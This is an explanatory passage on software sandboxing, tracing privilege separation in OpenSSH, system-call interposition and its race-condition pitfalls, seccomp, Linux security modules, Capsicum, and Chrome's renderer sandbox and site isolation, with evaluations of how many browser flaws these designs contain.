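Unix checks permission bits only after a program has named a file. A jail restricts access earlier, when somebody chooses which files to put inside it. Kamp and Watson argue that files outside the jail are safe because processes can't manipulate files "that they cannot address". Nobody has to maintain a list of forbidden files, and a careless permission setting on an outside file doesn't expose it to jailed programs. Zones treat processes in the same way. A program that tries to signal a process in another zone gets the same error as if that process did not exist, so it can't detect that the process ID is in use.

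Changing a program's root directory leaves its ambient authority in place but limits it to fewer files. Tymshare's compiler did not need the billing file, and if the staff had kept that file outside the compiler's root directory, no user could have tricked the compiler into overwriting it. But the compiler did need its own statistics file, and a user could still have named that file as the destination for the debugging output.

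Suppose an administrator sets up a jail for Alice's viewer and puts only the program, its supporting files and the stranger's file inside. The exploit works as before, but when the stranger's code tries to open `/home/alice/.ssh/key`, the kernel returns an error because the jail contains no such file. Even running as root inside the jail, the code could not read the key unless it also exploited a flaw in the kernel. If the administrator had included Alice's home directory for convenience, however, the viewer could read the key just as it could without a jail.

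A jailed program can still send data out if its jail has a working network address. It can contact the stranger's server and pass on whatever the jail holds, including any other document Alice has opened there. It may also be able to reach machines on her employer's network that trust connections from her machine. To prevent this, the administrator has to add firewall rules for the jail's address, a measure Kamp and Watson mention.

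Chroot and jails suit a hosting company better than they suit Alice. Only root can call chroot or create a jail, and the usual jail contained a complete installation of FreeBSD. Setting that up is reasonable for a customer who stays for years, but it is a lot of work just to open one file.

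## How can part of a program be made to run with fewer rights than its user?

Every process Alice starts normally gets all of her rights. A developer can limit this by splitting a program into several processes and leaving the risky work to one with few rights, or by having a process give up rights before it reads data from an untrusted source. Either way, the limits can come with the program, so Alice doesn't have to build a jail to open one file.

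### How OpenSSH's developers split the server

The OpenSSH server, which lets users log in remotely, accepts connections from anyone on the network. It originally handled each connection in a process that ran as root. The process needed root's rights to check passwords, sign messages with the machine's private key and start a shell under the user's UID. It couldn't give up root at the start because some of these jobs could come up at any time during a connection. A bug in the code that read network data could therefore let someone who had never logged in take control of the whole machine.

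In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe a technique called privilege separation. The server starts two processes for each connection: a monitor that keeps root's rights and an unprivileged child that handles the network traffic. Before the child accepts any data, it changes its root directory to an empty one and switches to an otherwise unused UID. When it needs an operation that requires root's rights, it sends the monitor a request. The monitor is an early example of a broker, a more privileged process that performs approved actions for a restricted one.

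The monitor accepts only a few kinds of request, and the list changes as the login proceeds.

| Stage | What the child may request | What the monitor returns |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the connection | Numbers for the key exchange, from a file the child can't open | The numbers |
| Start of the connection | A signature that proves the machine's identity | The signature |
| After the key exchange | A check of the user name | Whether that user may log in |
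| After the user name | A check of a password or of the user's own key | Whether the login succeeds |

The monitor grants each of the first three requests only once, and it shuts down if the child sends a request that the current stage doesn't permit. The child can request a signature but not the private key, so an attacker who takes over the child before login could get one signature but couldn't copy the key and impersonate the machine later.

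After a successful login the child should run as the user, but only root can change a process's UID. The child therefore passes its working data to the monitor and exits, and the monitor starts a new child under the user's UID to continue the connection. Compression complicated this handover because a compressed stream depends on everything that came before it, so the developers had to keep the compression library's data in memory shared by both processes. The user also needs a terminal, which only root can create, so the monitor opens one and sends the child the open file descriptor. Unix lets processes pass descriptors to each other, and the receiver can then use a file that it had no permission to open.

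The developers changed about 950 of the program's 44,000 lines and added about 3,000. Including libraries, roughly two thirds of the code (17,589 lines) now ran without privileges and one third (8,391 lines) ran with them. From this, Provos and colleagues estimated that two thirds of future bugs would give an attacker no extra privileges, which assumes that bugs are spread evenly through the code. Logging in took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775.

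Past flaws are better evidence for privilege separation than line counts. Provos and colleagues examined five flaws that had let attackers become root. Attackers could exploit three of them before logging in: an overflow in a function that processed network packets, a bug in the compression library and another in one of the login methods. With privilege separation, an attacker who used any of these would have been confined to the empty directory. The other two required a login first, and would have left the attacker with only that account's rights. Some of the five were still unknown when the developers wrote the new code, so they can't have designed it around those flaws. No review of OpenSSH's own source could have found the compression bug, because another project maintained that library.

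An attacker who controls the child process can still open network connections, use up processor time or attack the kernel through system calls. OpenSSH has nevertheless made privilege separation mandatory.

Anderson (2017) explains in *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques* why this method suited the server so well. The aim was to keep attackers away from root's powers, a restriction that UIDs and directories can express. The server also already ran as root, so it could call `chroot` and change UIDs. In Alice's case, by contrast, the files at risk are her own, and the viewer would need root's help to drop her rights. Shipping part of the viewer as a root-owned set-user-ID program could provide that help, but it would give attackers a new privileged program to target.

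### Janus and Systrace

*A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) describes a system built for almost exactly Alice's problem. Web browsers of the time opened downloaded documents in separate viewers. One of these, Ghostscript, displayed PostScript files. It had more than 60,000 lines of code, and in older versions a malicious document could read and write the user's files. Goldberg and colleagues assumed that such a program could do little harm if its access to the operating system was restricted. They called this sandboxing, and "sandbox" is now the general word for an environment in which a program can reach only what someone has given it.

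Their tool, Janus, was an ordinary process that used a debugging feature of the Solaris operating system to stop the viewer at chosen system calls. Janus checked each of these calls against a policy made of lines such as `path allow read,write /tmp/*`, and refused any call that no line allowed. If the stranger's code in Alice's viewer tried to open her SSH key, it would get an error. Network connections would also fail, except one to the display. Any program with access to the display could interfere with other programs' windows, so Janus gave the viewer a separate display inside a single window.

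This approach, system call interposition, required no changes to the viewer and no help from an administrator. Goldberg and colleagues had considered adding protection to the kernel, but thought that few people would install it and that a bug there could make the machine less safe. Later versions of Janus moved part of the work into a kernel module because the standard debugging features proved too weak. OpenBSD included Provos's Systrace, which had a similar design.

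Garfinkel, in *Traps and Pitfalls*, a 2003 account of building Janus, describes many ways to get this wrong. The best known is a gap between checking an argument and using it. A program can have several threads, which run at the same time and share one memory. If the stranger's code controls two threads in Alice's viewer, it can do the following:

1. The first thread calls `open` and passes the address in memory where the name `/tmp/page` is stored.
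2. Janus pauses that thread, reads the name and approves the call.
3. The second thread overwrites the name with `/home/alice/.ssh/key`.
4. The kernel resumes the call, reads the name from memory and opens the key.

Janus's developers closed this gap by copying the name into the kernel's memory before checking it. But the file that the name refers to can still change. `/tmp/page` might be a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another path, and a second process could point it somewhere else after the check. Garfinkel tried to prevent this by forbidding certain operations. Banning the creation of links to protected files failed because an attacker could rename an existing link. Banning the creation or renaming of any link failed because the attacker could rename the directory that held one. Refusing to open links failed because any directory along the path might itself be a link. Anderson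 explains that a path is "a list of instructions, not a name". Another process can rearrange the directories while the kernel follows those instructions.

Some other mistakes were simpler. Janus kept its own record of what each of a program's descriptors referred to, but its programmers forgot about a system call that copies one descriptor over another. A program could use that call to get approval for a kind of network connection that the policy forbade. The programmers knew Unix well, and several other people read the code over the next few years without noticing the mistake. Refusing a call can also do damage, because many programs start as root, use `setuid` to switch to a weaker account and never check that the switch worked. A sandbox that blocks `setuid` leaves these programs running as root.

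Garfinkel offered remedies for many of these problems, but Anderson argues that no patch can fix the approach, because the check and the action it approves are separate events. OpenBSD removed Systrace in 2016.

### Seccomp

Linux developers moved the check into the kernel and made it much simpler. The first version of seccomp, from 2005, allowed a process only four system calls: `read`, `write`, one to exit and one to return from handling a signal. The kernel killed any process that made another call. A process could open the files it needed and then enter this mode to do its computation, so an exploit could not open anything else. Few real programs can work with only these calls. Chrome's developers needed over a thousand lines of assembly code to have other calls carried out for a confined process.

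The 2012 version lets a process supply its own filter, a short program that the kernel runs before each system call. Programmers write filters in BPF, a language designed for sorting network packets, or use a library that generates it. In plain words, a filter for a very simple viewer might be:

```
if the architecture is not x86-64           kill the process
if the call is read, write, fstat or close  allow
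if the call is brk (get more memory)        allow
if the call is exit_group                   allow
if the call is openat                       return "permission denied"
otherwise                                   kill the process
```

The viewer would open the stranger's file and connect to the display before installing this filter. After that, the stranger's code could not open Alice's key or connect to a server. The first line is needed because system call numbers differ between architectures. On 64-bit x86 Linux, number 5 is `fstat`, which only returns information about an open file. In the 32-bit numbering, which many 64-bit kernels also accept, it is `open`. Without the first line, an exploit could use the 32-bit numbering to get past the filter.

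Suppose the viewer has to load fonts while it runs, so the developer allows `openat`. The filter receives the call's arguments as numbers. One identifies a starting directory, another is the memory address where the file name begins, and a third specifies whether to open the file for reading or writing. The filter can allow only reading, but it can't distinguish a font from the SSH key because it can't read the file name stored at that address.

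The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* presents filters' inability to follow pointers as a safeguard. Another thread can't swap a file name between the check and the use, as it could under Janus. However, this also means a filter must allow opening either all the files Alice can read or none of them.

System call filtering is meant to shrink the kernel's attack surface, and the documentation also states that it "isn't a sandbox". Most programs never use many of the available system calls, and blocking those calls stops an attacker from exploiting kernel bugs that can be reached only through them. Filters are easy to get wrong, though. Anderson gives the example of a filter that permits `openat` but not `open`, even though `openat` can do the same thing.

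A process can't remove a filter it has installed, and its children inherit the filter. A process without administrative privileges can install a filter only after permanently giving up the ability to gain rights by running set-user-ID programs. Otherwise an attacker could start a root-owned program under a filter that made `setuid` fail, and cause the same accident Garfinkel described.

Newer kernels let a filter pass a call to a supervising process. The supervisor can copy the file name, check it, open the file itself and place the open descriptor in the confined process. This resembles Janus, but the program receives the file the supervisor opened, so changing the name afterwards has no effect.

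OpenBSD's `pledge`, released in 2016, is easier to use because a program lists broad groups of operations, such as reading files, instead of writing a filter. Anderson objects that the groups are too broad for complex programs. A program that needs to write a single private file must ask for permission to write files in general, and can then write to any file its user can.

### SELinux, AppArmor and Landlock

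Alice can change the permission bits on her own files, and so can any program she runs. Mandatory access control adds rules that neither she nor her programs can change. Linux supports such rules through a shared kernel framework, Linux Security Modules. At many points before the kernel uses a file, socket or process, it calls a hook that lets a security module refuse the operation. The hook for opening a file runs after the kernel has found the file, so a program can't evade the check by changing which file the name refers to.

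SELinux, one of these modules, attaches a label to every process and file. For example, the rule `allow viewer_t document_t:file { open read };` lets processes with the viewer's label read files with the document label. Alice's key would have a different label. If no rule let the viewer read files with that label, the kernel would refuse the request even though the permission bits allowed it. AppArmor, another module, gives each program a profile listing the file paths it may use, so the files don't need labels.

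An administrator can apply either module to a program whose developers did nothing about security. But someone has to describe the program's behaviour a second time, in a policy separate from its code. Anderson notes that an AppArmor profile can run to hundreds of lines, and that developers notice a missing permission more readily than an excessive one. Watson, Anderson and colleagues found in *Capsicum* that Fedora's SELinux policy for Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome, gave all the browser's sandboxes the same label and let them read everything in `/etc`, the directory for system settings. The rules are also hard to adapt to what the user is doing. They can let Alice's viewer read her documents, but can't limit it to the one she has opened.

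Landlock, part of Linux since 2021, uses the same hooks but lets a program write its own rules restricting access to files and the network. Any process can use it, even one without privileges (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). The program lists the directories it still needs and what it may do in each, then has the kernel apply the list to it and to any child processes it starts later. Alice's viewer could give up access to her home directory and still read the fonts. The rules can only take rights away, because a request must still pass the permission bits and any other active module.

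Landlock can therefore distinguish between files, which a seccomp filter can't do. It doesn't cover everything, and its developers have had to add rights one at a time. *Landlock LSM*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes a right for connecting to other processes through sockets that have file names. Garfinkel had listed such sockets among the indirect routes that sandbox builders overlook.

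### Object capabilities and Capsicum

All of these methods start with a process that has its user's ambient authority, then remove some of it. With object capabilities, a process instead starts with no authority and can use only the handles it receives. Dennis and Van Horn described the idea in 1966. In their design, the kernel keeps a list of capabilities for each process, and the process refers to a capability by its position in the list. As Randal explains, a process could give a subprocess only capabilities that it already had.

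Several groups built computers around this idea, with mixed results. Intel's 1981 version was up to 95 times slower than rival processors on some tests, and interest in the idea declined during the 1980s. But part of it survived in Unix. Anderson traces the file descriptor through Multics to Dennis and Van Horn, and a descriptor is still a position in a list that the kernel keeps.

Watson and colleagues built Capsicum on this in 2010, as an addition to FreeBSD. A process that calls `cap_enter` enters capability mode, which neither it nor its children can leave. In this mode it can't use any name shared across the machine, such as a file path, process number or network address. It can use only the descriptors it already has, others it derives from them, and any that another process sends it. If it has a descriptor for the directory `/lib`, it can open files below that directory but can't use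 `..` to reach anything outside it.

Capsicum enforces this inside the kernel function that looks up every path, so there is no gap between the check and the use. This also catches path lookups that a list of system calls would miss. For example, a process can run a program from an open descriptor without giving any path, but the program file usually contains the path of a second file, which the kernel then opens. Capsicum also divides what a process can do with a descriptor into about 60 separate rights, and a program can remove the ones it doesn't need. On ordinary Unix, by contrast, a process with a read-only descriptor for one of Alice's files can still change that file's permission bits if it runs as Alice.

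The compression program gzip, for example, normally runs with all of its user's rights, though its compression code has had security flaws. In the converted version, the main process opens the input and output files and passes the two descriptors to a second process in capability mode, which does the compression. A malicious file could take over that second process and ruin the output, but couldn't get at Alice's key. The change added 409 lines, about 16% of the program, and 2.4 milliseconds each time it started. The first converted version ran faster than the original because its developers had forgotten to pass on the user's chosen compression level.

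Capability mode could also have prevented Hardy's accident with the billing file. The compiler would start with one descriptor for the statistics file and another, opened with the user's rights, for the debugging output. Giving the compiler the name BILL would have no effect, because the compiler couldn't open files by name. Ordinary Unix programs can accept descriptors too, but the problem returns if a programmer forgets and calls `open`.

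### Why filters spread further

Capsicum can require little code. Watson and colleagues sandboxed Chromium with about 100 lines, while a sandbox based on the original seccomp took 11,301. But they were comparing their own design with its rivals, Chromium's developers had already split the browser into processes, and seccomp filters did not exist yet.

Filters have since become much more common. Rutgers University's course notes list browsers, service managers and container systems such as Docker as software that uses them. This is surely partly because far more machines run Linux than FreeBSD. Filters also require fewer changes to existing software. A launcher can install a filter and then start a program that wasn't written with seccomp in mind, and the program will work as long as the filter allows the calls it makes.

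In capability mode, the same program would fail the first time it tried to open a file by name. Even a program that seems ready for capability mode can fail later. Watson and colleagues needed only two lines of code to put tcpdump, which displays network traffic, into capability mode, but it could then no longer look up the names of other machines. A system library had waited until the first lookup to open its settings file, and capability mode blocked it. They consider the work of adapting programs the largest single problem with Capsicum and with privilege separation in general, since a developer has to split one program into several that exchange messages and find everything each one needs.

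A filter avoids that work by leaving the program's ambient authority in place. If Alice's viewer runs unchanged under a filter that allows `openat`, the stranger's code can still read her key.

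## How did Chrome keep a compromised web page away from the user's files?

Chrome runs the code that interprets web pages in a process that can open almost none of the user's files. A second process keeps the user's rights and gives a page only the files the user picks for it. Google released this design in 2008. OpenSSH's developers had already used the same technique, called privilege separation, on a server. Chrome applied it to a program that millions of people ran on their own computers.

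### The single-process browser

In 2008 most browsers still did everything in one process, as NCSA Mosaic had in 1993. That process fetched pages, decoded images, ran scripts and saved downloads. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) calls such browsers monolithic. If Alice visited a page whose image exploited a bug in the image decoder, the attacker's code ran with all her rights. It could read her SSH key, send it over the network, and install a program that kept running after she closed the browser.

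Two existing products dealt with part of this problem. Internet Explorer 7 on Windows Vista could run in a mode that stopped it from writing to the user's files, but an attacker could still read them and send them away. VMware offered a copy of Firefox inside a virtual machine, which kept all the user's files out of reach, but the user then couldn't attach a photo to a webmail message because the browser couldn't read it.

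### How Chrome divides the work

Chrome has a browser process, which acts for the user and has all her rights, and renderers, which act for "the web" and run in a sandbox. (Barth and colleagues call the browser process the "browser kernel", but it is an ordinary process, not part of the operating system's kernel.) The 2008 version had roughly one renderer per tab.

| Renderer | Browser process |
|---|---|
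| Parsing HTML, CSS and XML | Windows, tabs and the location bar |
| Running JavaScript | Network connections and encryption |
| Decoding images | Cookies, history and saved passwords |
| Matching regular expressions | Downloads and the disk cache |
| Laying out and drawing the page | The clipboard |

The renderers do most of the parsing because parsers had caused many of the flaws in earlier browsers. They even decode the small icon that a website can supply for the browser to show beside its name. The browser process fetches the icon file, sends it to a renderer, gets back a plain grid of pixels, and copies that to the screen. However, the browser process itself reads the headers of each network reply and decompresses the contents, because moving those jobs would have made the network code slower and more complicated.

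Chrome had to work with existing websites, or people wouldn't have used it. The Chrome team ran 10,115 compatibility tests, of which the browser passed 99%, and manually visited the 500 most popular sites. To stay compatible, the browser process also treats each renderer as a black box that takes in HTML and produces images. It doesn't try to identify which site's script is behind a request. This keeps the checks simple, but any right the browser process grants goes to the whole renderer.

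Plug-ins such as Flash Player ran outside the sandbox with the user's full rights, because they were designed to use the webcam, microphone and disk directly. Reis, Barth and Pizano write in *Browser Security* that Chrome relied on the plug-ins' makers to keep them secure. An attacker who could exploit a bug in Flash could therefore reach the user's files without breaking out of the sandbox.

### Which attacks the designers had in mind

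Barth and colleagues assume an attacker who owns a web address with a valid certificate, which cost about $5, and who can get people to visit it. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers attracted a quarter of a million visitors for about $50. The attacker also knows an unpatched flaw that lets a page run any code in the browser. Even then, Chrome is meant to stop the attacker from installing lasting malware, recording what the user types in other programs, or reading the user's files.

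The paper also lists attacks the design does not prevent. An attacker who controls a renderer can convincingly imitate an honest site. The attacker can also act as any website, and so read every site's cookies and saved passwords. A later version of Chrome addressed this by separating websites from one another. The attacker can reach servers behind a company's firewall too, because the renderer can have the browser process fetch any web address. Website operators remain responsible for flaws in their own sites.

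The design therefore protects Alice's key by preventing the stranger's code from reading it. It does little to stop that code from sending out whatever it can read, because ordinary pages constantly request images and scripts from other sites, and any of those requests can carry data.

### Loading a page

Suppose Alice visits a page that contains a hostile image. In the 2008 version, the following happens:

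1. Alice types the address. The operating system delivers her keystrokes to the browser process, which doesn't pass them on, because she is typing in the location bar.
2. The browser process connects to the site and gives the HTML to a renderer without parsing it.
3. The renderer parses the HTML, finds the address of the image, and asks the browser process to fetch it.
4. The browser process checks the type of address. Every renderer may request web addresses, but one that displays web pages may not request addresses starting with `file:`, which refer to the user's own disk. The image has a web address, so the browser process fetches it and passes it on undecoded.
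5. The renderer decodes the image, and the exploit takes over the renderer.
6. The renderer sends a picture of the finished page, and the browser process copies it into the part of the window reserved for pages.

The stranger's code can now put any picture in that part of the window, but it can't paint over the location bar. (The first beta had a gap here, because renderers could draw drop-down menus anywhere on the screen.) It receives what Alice types into the page but not what she types elsewhere. The operating system blocks it from opening her key directly, and the browser process rejects any request for the key through a `file:` address.

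### Choosing a file to upload

Some pages have a good reason to receive a file. If Alice wants to put a holiday photo on a photo-sharing site, Chrome handles the upload like this:

1. Alice clicks the site's button for choosing a file.
2. The browser process opens the file picker, a window that lists her files. The picker belongs to the browser process, so the renderer doesn't get the list.
3. Alice selects `beach.jpg`. The browser process records that this renderer may upload that file.
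4. The renderer asks for `beach.jpg` to go to the site. The browser process finds the file in its record for this renderer and allows the upload.

If the stranger's code controlled the renderer, it could ask the browser process for Alice's SSH key in the last step. The browser process would find no record that she had chosen that file and would refuse the request.

Barth and colleagues took this idea, known as a powerbox, from an experimental browser built on object capabilities. When Alice picks the photo, she both names it and grants access to it, just as a user would by giving Hardy's compiler an open file instead of a file name. She doesn't have to answer a separate permission question, and the access she grants matches what she was trying to do. Dragging a file onto a page has the same effect.

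The grant is still wider than Alice would probably guess. It lasts until the renderer exits, and it allows uploads to any website. If she sends her payslip to her bank and a hostile advertisement then takes over the same renderer, the attacker can upload the payslip too. The grant also has to come from a real choice by the user, so Chromium's current threat model requires that a compromised renderer can't forge a click that gives a website extra rights. Chromium's *Validate file uploads using unguessable tokens* proposes adding a token to the upload check that an attacker can't guess.

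Downloads need a similar restriction, so the browser process puts them in one designated folder and refuses file names with a special meaning to Windows, such as `Desktop.ini`.

### The sandbox on Windows

All this works only if the renderer cannot bypass the browser process. Chrome first ran only on Windows, and its developers built the sandbox from existing Windows features.

Every Windows process carries an access token, which Chromium's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) compares to an ID card. The token lists the user, the user's groups, and any special privileges. Files and many other objects have access control lists, and each time a process tries to open such an object, Windows compares the process's token with the object's list.

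Before a renderer handles any web content, Chrome removes the privileges from the renderer's token and marks its groups as "deny only", so Windows can use them to deny access but not to grant it. Chrome also turns the token into a restricted token, which has a second list of identities. Windows then checks access once with each list, and both checks must succeed. The second list contains only a null identity, to which nobody grants any access. If the access list on Alice's key allows her to read it, her file manager can open the key but the renderer can't, even though both processes belong to her.

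Some resources, including the screen, the keyboard and the clipboard, have no access control list. Chrome protects these partly by placing each renderer in a job object, a Windows feature that limits what a group of processes may do. The job object stops the renderer from using the clipboard, starting other processes or changing system settings. It could also limit processor time and memory, but Chrome doesn't use it for that, so a page can still slow down the machine.

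Chrome also gives the renderers a separate desktop that never appears on the screen. Programs with windows on the same desktop can send each other messages without any security check, and can be used to watch the keyboard. Windows keeps its own login screen on a separate desktop to protect passwords from other programs.

A process this restricted could not start, because Windows has to read many files to load a program. Chromium's *Sandbox*, the current description of the Windows design, explains that a renderer starts with a nearly normal token and then permanently gives it up. After that, almost everything it uses comes from the browser process as an open handle, the Windows counterpart of a file descriptor. Fonts needed a different solution, because the renderer would normally read them from the system's font folder, which the sandbox blocks. Reis and colleagues had the browser process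 load each font into a cache that all processes on the machine could use.

The sandbox can also intercept certain Windows calls and forward them to the browser process, which checks them against a policy. One rule might allow a process to read files in a single log folder. Janus also intercepted calls, but it relied on interception for its security. Chrome does so only to keep older code working, and an attacker who bypasses the interception still has a token that grants access to almost nothing.

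The Windows sandbox has some gaps. USB sticks often use an old file system, FAT32, that has no access control lists, so a compromised renderer can read and write the files on them. Other companies' software may leave files open to everyone, or load its own code into every process and weaken the sandbox. Chrome has added more layers since 2008. Renderers now run at the lowest of Windows's five integrity levels, a form of mandatory access control, and the sandbox can use another Windows feature to cut off network access. Chrome also blocks renderers from calling one large part of the Windows kernel, but Chromium's developers know of no practical way to stop sandboxed code from calling system services in general.

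### The sandbox on Linux

Linux has no restricted tokens, and when Chrome came to Linux, a program usually needed root's rights to put itself in an emptier environment. Chrome therefore installed a small helper program that belonged to root and had the set-user-ID bit on. According to Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox*, the helper does the following for a renderer:

1. It puts the process in new namespaces, which give it its own view of the machine, with no other programs' processes and no network.
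2. It uses `chroot` to change the root directory to an empty, read-only one.
3. It drops the Linux capabilities that the process inherited.
4. It switches from root back to Alice's UID.

The renderer still runs under Alice's account, but its file tree is empty, so it can't reach her key. It also no longer has the root privileges that made chroot easy to escape.

A root-owned helper is a target for attackers, so since version 43 Chrome has not used one wherever the kernel lets an ordinary user's process create namespaces. Chrome keeps the helper for older kernels.

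Chrome then adds a seccomp filter as a second layer. According to Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing*, namespaces and the empty directory keep the renderer away from files, the network and other processes, while the filter reduces the kernel's attack surface. A filter would be a poor way to isolate the renderer from those resources, because it is hard to predict everything that a set of allowed system calls makes possible. One process might interfere with another just by opening the right entry under `/proc`, where Linux presents information about running processes as files. Chrome no longer uses SELinux or AppArmor. Its developers would like to use Landlock but haven't yet.

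### The 2008 evaluation

To estimate how much the design would help, Barth and colleagues took all 129 security flaws that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched between July 2007 and July 2008, and worked out which of Chrome's two parts each flaw would have been in. They placed 87 of them, or 67%, in the renderer.

Many of those flaws were fairly mild. One let a site learn the address of the page that the user had visited before. The sandbox exists for the flaws that let an attacker run any code, and there were 54 of these:

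| Browser | In the renderer | In the browser process | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Firefox | 19 | 5 | 0 |
| Safari | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 38 | 11 | 5 |

The sandbox would have contained the 38 flaws in the renderer, which made up 70% of the most serious ones. Eight of the 11 flaws in the browser process came from passing badly checked input to the operating system, for example when the browser hands a link to another program. Moving more code into the sandbox would not have fixed those eight, because some process still has to make the calls to the operating system.

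The 70% figure is a reasonable estimate of where serious browser bugs lay, but it doesn't measure how many attacks Chrome would stop. Barth and colleagues were evaluating their own design, and they acknowledge that counting flaws is imperfect. Makers of closed-source browsers didn't have to disclose the flaws they found themselves, and a single Firefox entry could stand for 20 or 30 bugs. The count also left out plug-ins such as Flash, where a flaw would have given an attacker all of the user's rights in Chrome.

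A bug that the team discovered after building the sandbox gives more direct evidence. An XML document can include text from another address, and Chrome's XML parser didn't check which addresses a page was allowed to use. A hostile page could therefore try to read one of the user's files. When the developers tested this, the renderer passed the request along, but the browser process refused it because it was for a `file:` address. Requests for pages on other websites still succeeded, as expected under the threat model.

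### The Rule of 2

The browser process can't avoid untrusted data altogether, so its developers need a way to decide which code may run there. *The Rule Of 2*, in *Chromium Docs*, limits developers to combining at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language, and high privilege. Willison (2025) dates the rule to 2019.

Input is untrustworthy if it comes from an arbitrary source on the internet, unless its format is so simple that a programmer can be sure of handling it correctly. Unsafe languages include C and C++, in which a mistake can let a program read or overwrite the wrong part of its memory. Rust and Java normally prevent this. A process has high privilege if it can do whatever the user can do.

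| Task | Untrustworthy input | Unsafe language | High privilege | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a web image in a renderer | Yes | Yes, C++ | No | Yes |
| Reading JSON, a common data format, in the browser process | Yes | No, Rust | Yes | Yes |
| Reading data with proof that it came from Google | No | Yes, C++ | Yes | Yes |
| Handling network traffic on Windows | Yes | Yes, C++ | Yes | No, but Chrome still does it |

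The rule concentrates on memory errors because they account for most serious bugs. Chromium's *Memory safety* examined 912 serious bugs reported since 2015 and found that about 70% were memory errors. When a privileged process needs a complicated file, a sandboxed process usually decodes the file first and passes on a much simpler version, as Chrome did with website icons in 2008.

Chromium makes some exceptions. The browser process has to read messages from renderers that an attacker may control, and it does so in C++ because the messages must be fast. The developers accept the risk, but keep the message format simple and test it heavily. The network code is a known violation. Chrome has moved it from the browser process into a separate process, but on Windows that process has no sandbox by default. The Chrome Security team was still experimenting with one in early 2026.

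### Attacks on Chrome since then

Attackers continue to find bugs in the renderer. From January to 10 November 2026, Google patched eight Chrome flaws that attackers were already using. *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the latest was in the XML component. HotHardware's *Chrome Users Need To Update Now As Google Patches Another Active Zero-Day* lists the first five: two in the JavaScript engine, one in the CSS code and two in graphics code. Two more flaws in the JavaScript engine followed in September. Six of the eight were in components that the 2008 design assigned to the renderer.

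Google said both September flaws could let an attacker run code "inside the sandbox", according to Help Net Security's *Google patches actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-85046)* (2026) and *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (2026). An attacker who wants the user's files needs a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

Some attackers have found ways out of the sandbox. In March 2025 the security company Kaspersky found malware that infected computers as soon as people clicked a link in an email, apparently to spy on Russian media outlets and educational institutions. MITRE's *CVE-2025-2783* (2025), the public record of the flaw, places it in the Windows version of Mojo, the part of Chrome that carries messages between its processes. Kaspersky never obtained the other exploit, which first ran the attackers' code, but Google's fix to Mojo was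 enough to block the whole attack. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8580* (2026) records another possible escape through Mojo the following year. Chrome can't remove this part of the attack surface, because a renderer has to send messages to do its job.

The operating system and the hardware's own software are also part of the trusted computing base. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Look What You Made Us Patch* that all the browser sandbox escapes discovered in 2025 depended on a component of the particular operating system or hardware, and that none would have worked against the browser sandbox in general. They also report that browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 90 flaws that attackers exploited that year before a patch was available, a marked fall from 2021 and 2022. They take this as a sign that stronger browser defences are working, though attackers may also have become better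 at hiding.

Chromium's developers expect little more security from sandboxing alone. Every additional sandbox needs another process, and processes use memory, which is a particular problem on phones. The developers have had to hold back some features because a new process for handling untrusted data would have used too much memory. The project now puts more effort into preventing memory errors, with safer languages and stricter use of C++, so that sandboxes have fewer bugs to contain.

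## How did Chrome come to separate websites from one another?

Chrome now runs each website in its own renderer process, and the browser process keeps a record of which website each renderer may act for. Google turned this on for desktop users in 2018. Chrome's original 2008 design protected Alice's files from websites, but anyone who took over a renderer could still act as any website. By then, much of what an attacker might want from Alice, such as her email and bank statements, was on websites rather than her disk.

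### The same-origin policy

Browsers keep websites apart with the same-origin policy. A page's origin is its protocol, full host name and port (a number that identifies a service on a machine). A script can read or change another page's contents only if both pages have the same origin. If the origins differ, the script can do only a few things, such as send the other page a message or close its window.

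A site is broader than an origin. It consists of the protocol and the registered domain name, and ignores subdomains and ports. Compare some addresses with a page that Alice's bank serves over HTTPS from `www.bank.example`, port 443:

| Protocol | Host | Port | Same origin? | Same site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | `www.bank.example` | 443 | Yes | Yes |
| HTTPS | `cards.bank.example` | 443 | No | Yes |
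| HTTPS | `www.bank.example` | 8443 | No | Yes |
| HTTP | `www.bank.example` | 80 | No | No |
| HTTPS | `recipes.example` | 443 | No | No |

The policy makes a large exception for images, scripts and style sheets, which any page may embed from any site. When the browser requests one of these files, it attaches the cookies of the site that receives the request, even if a page from another site caused the request. Cross-site request forgery, a form of Hardy's confused deputy problem, depends on this behavior. The browser limits the damage by letting the page show the image or run the script but not read the file's contents.

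In 2008 only the renderer enforced this policy, by comparing the two pages' origins whenever a script tried to access another page. Barth and colleagues kept the browser process's checks simple by not having it track which site a renderer was acting for. An attacker who took over a renderer could therefore skip the comparison, or request another site's cookies without the browser process detecting it.

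Some attackers didn't need full control of the renderer. Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, counted 94 bugs reported in Chrome from 2014 to 2018 that let a page get around the same-origin policy and read pages from other origins.

### Which pages have to share a process?

The obvious fix is to put different websites in different processes, but that requires deciding where one program on the web ends and another begins. Programs on an operating system are easy to tell apart because a user starts each one separately, whereas a browser has a collection of pages, some of which work together.

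Reis and Gribble (2009), in *Isolating Web Programs in Modern Browser Architectures*, found that giving every page its own process would break ordinary websites. For example, a travel site may open a calendar in a small window that then fills in a date on the first page. Dividing pages by origin fails too, because a page can change its origin while it runs. If pages from `www.bank.example` and `cards.bank.example` both set `document.domain` to `bank.example`, they can read each other. Up to 13.4% of page loads still set `document.domain` in 2018.

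They defined a web program as a set of related pages that provide one service, and a web program instance as one running copy of it. Gmail's main page, embedded pages and chat windows form a single program. If Alice opens Gmail twice in unrelated windows, she has two instances, just as she has two processes when she starts her file viewer twice.

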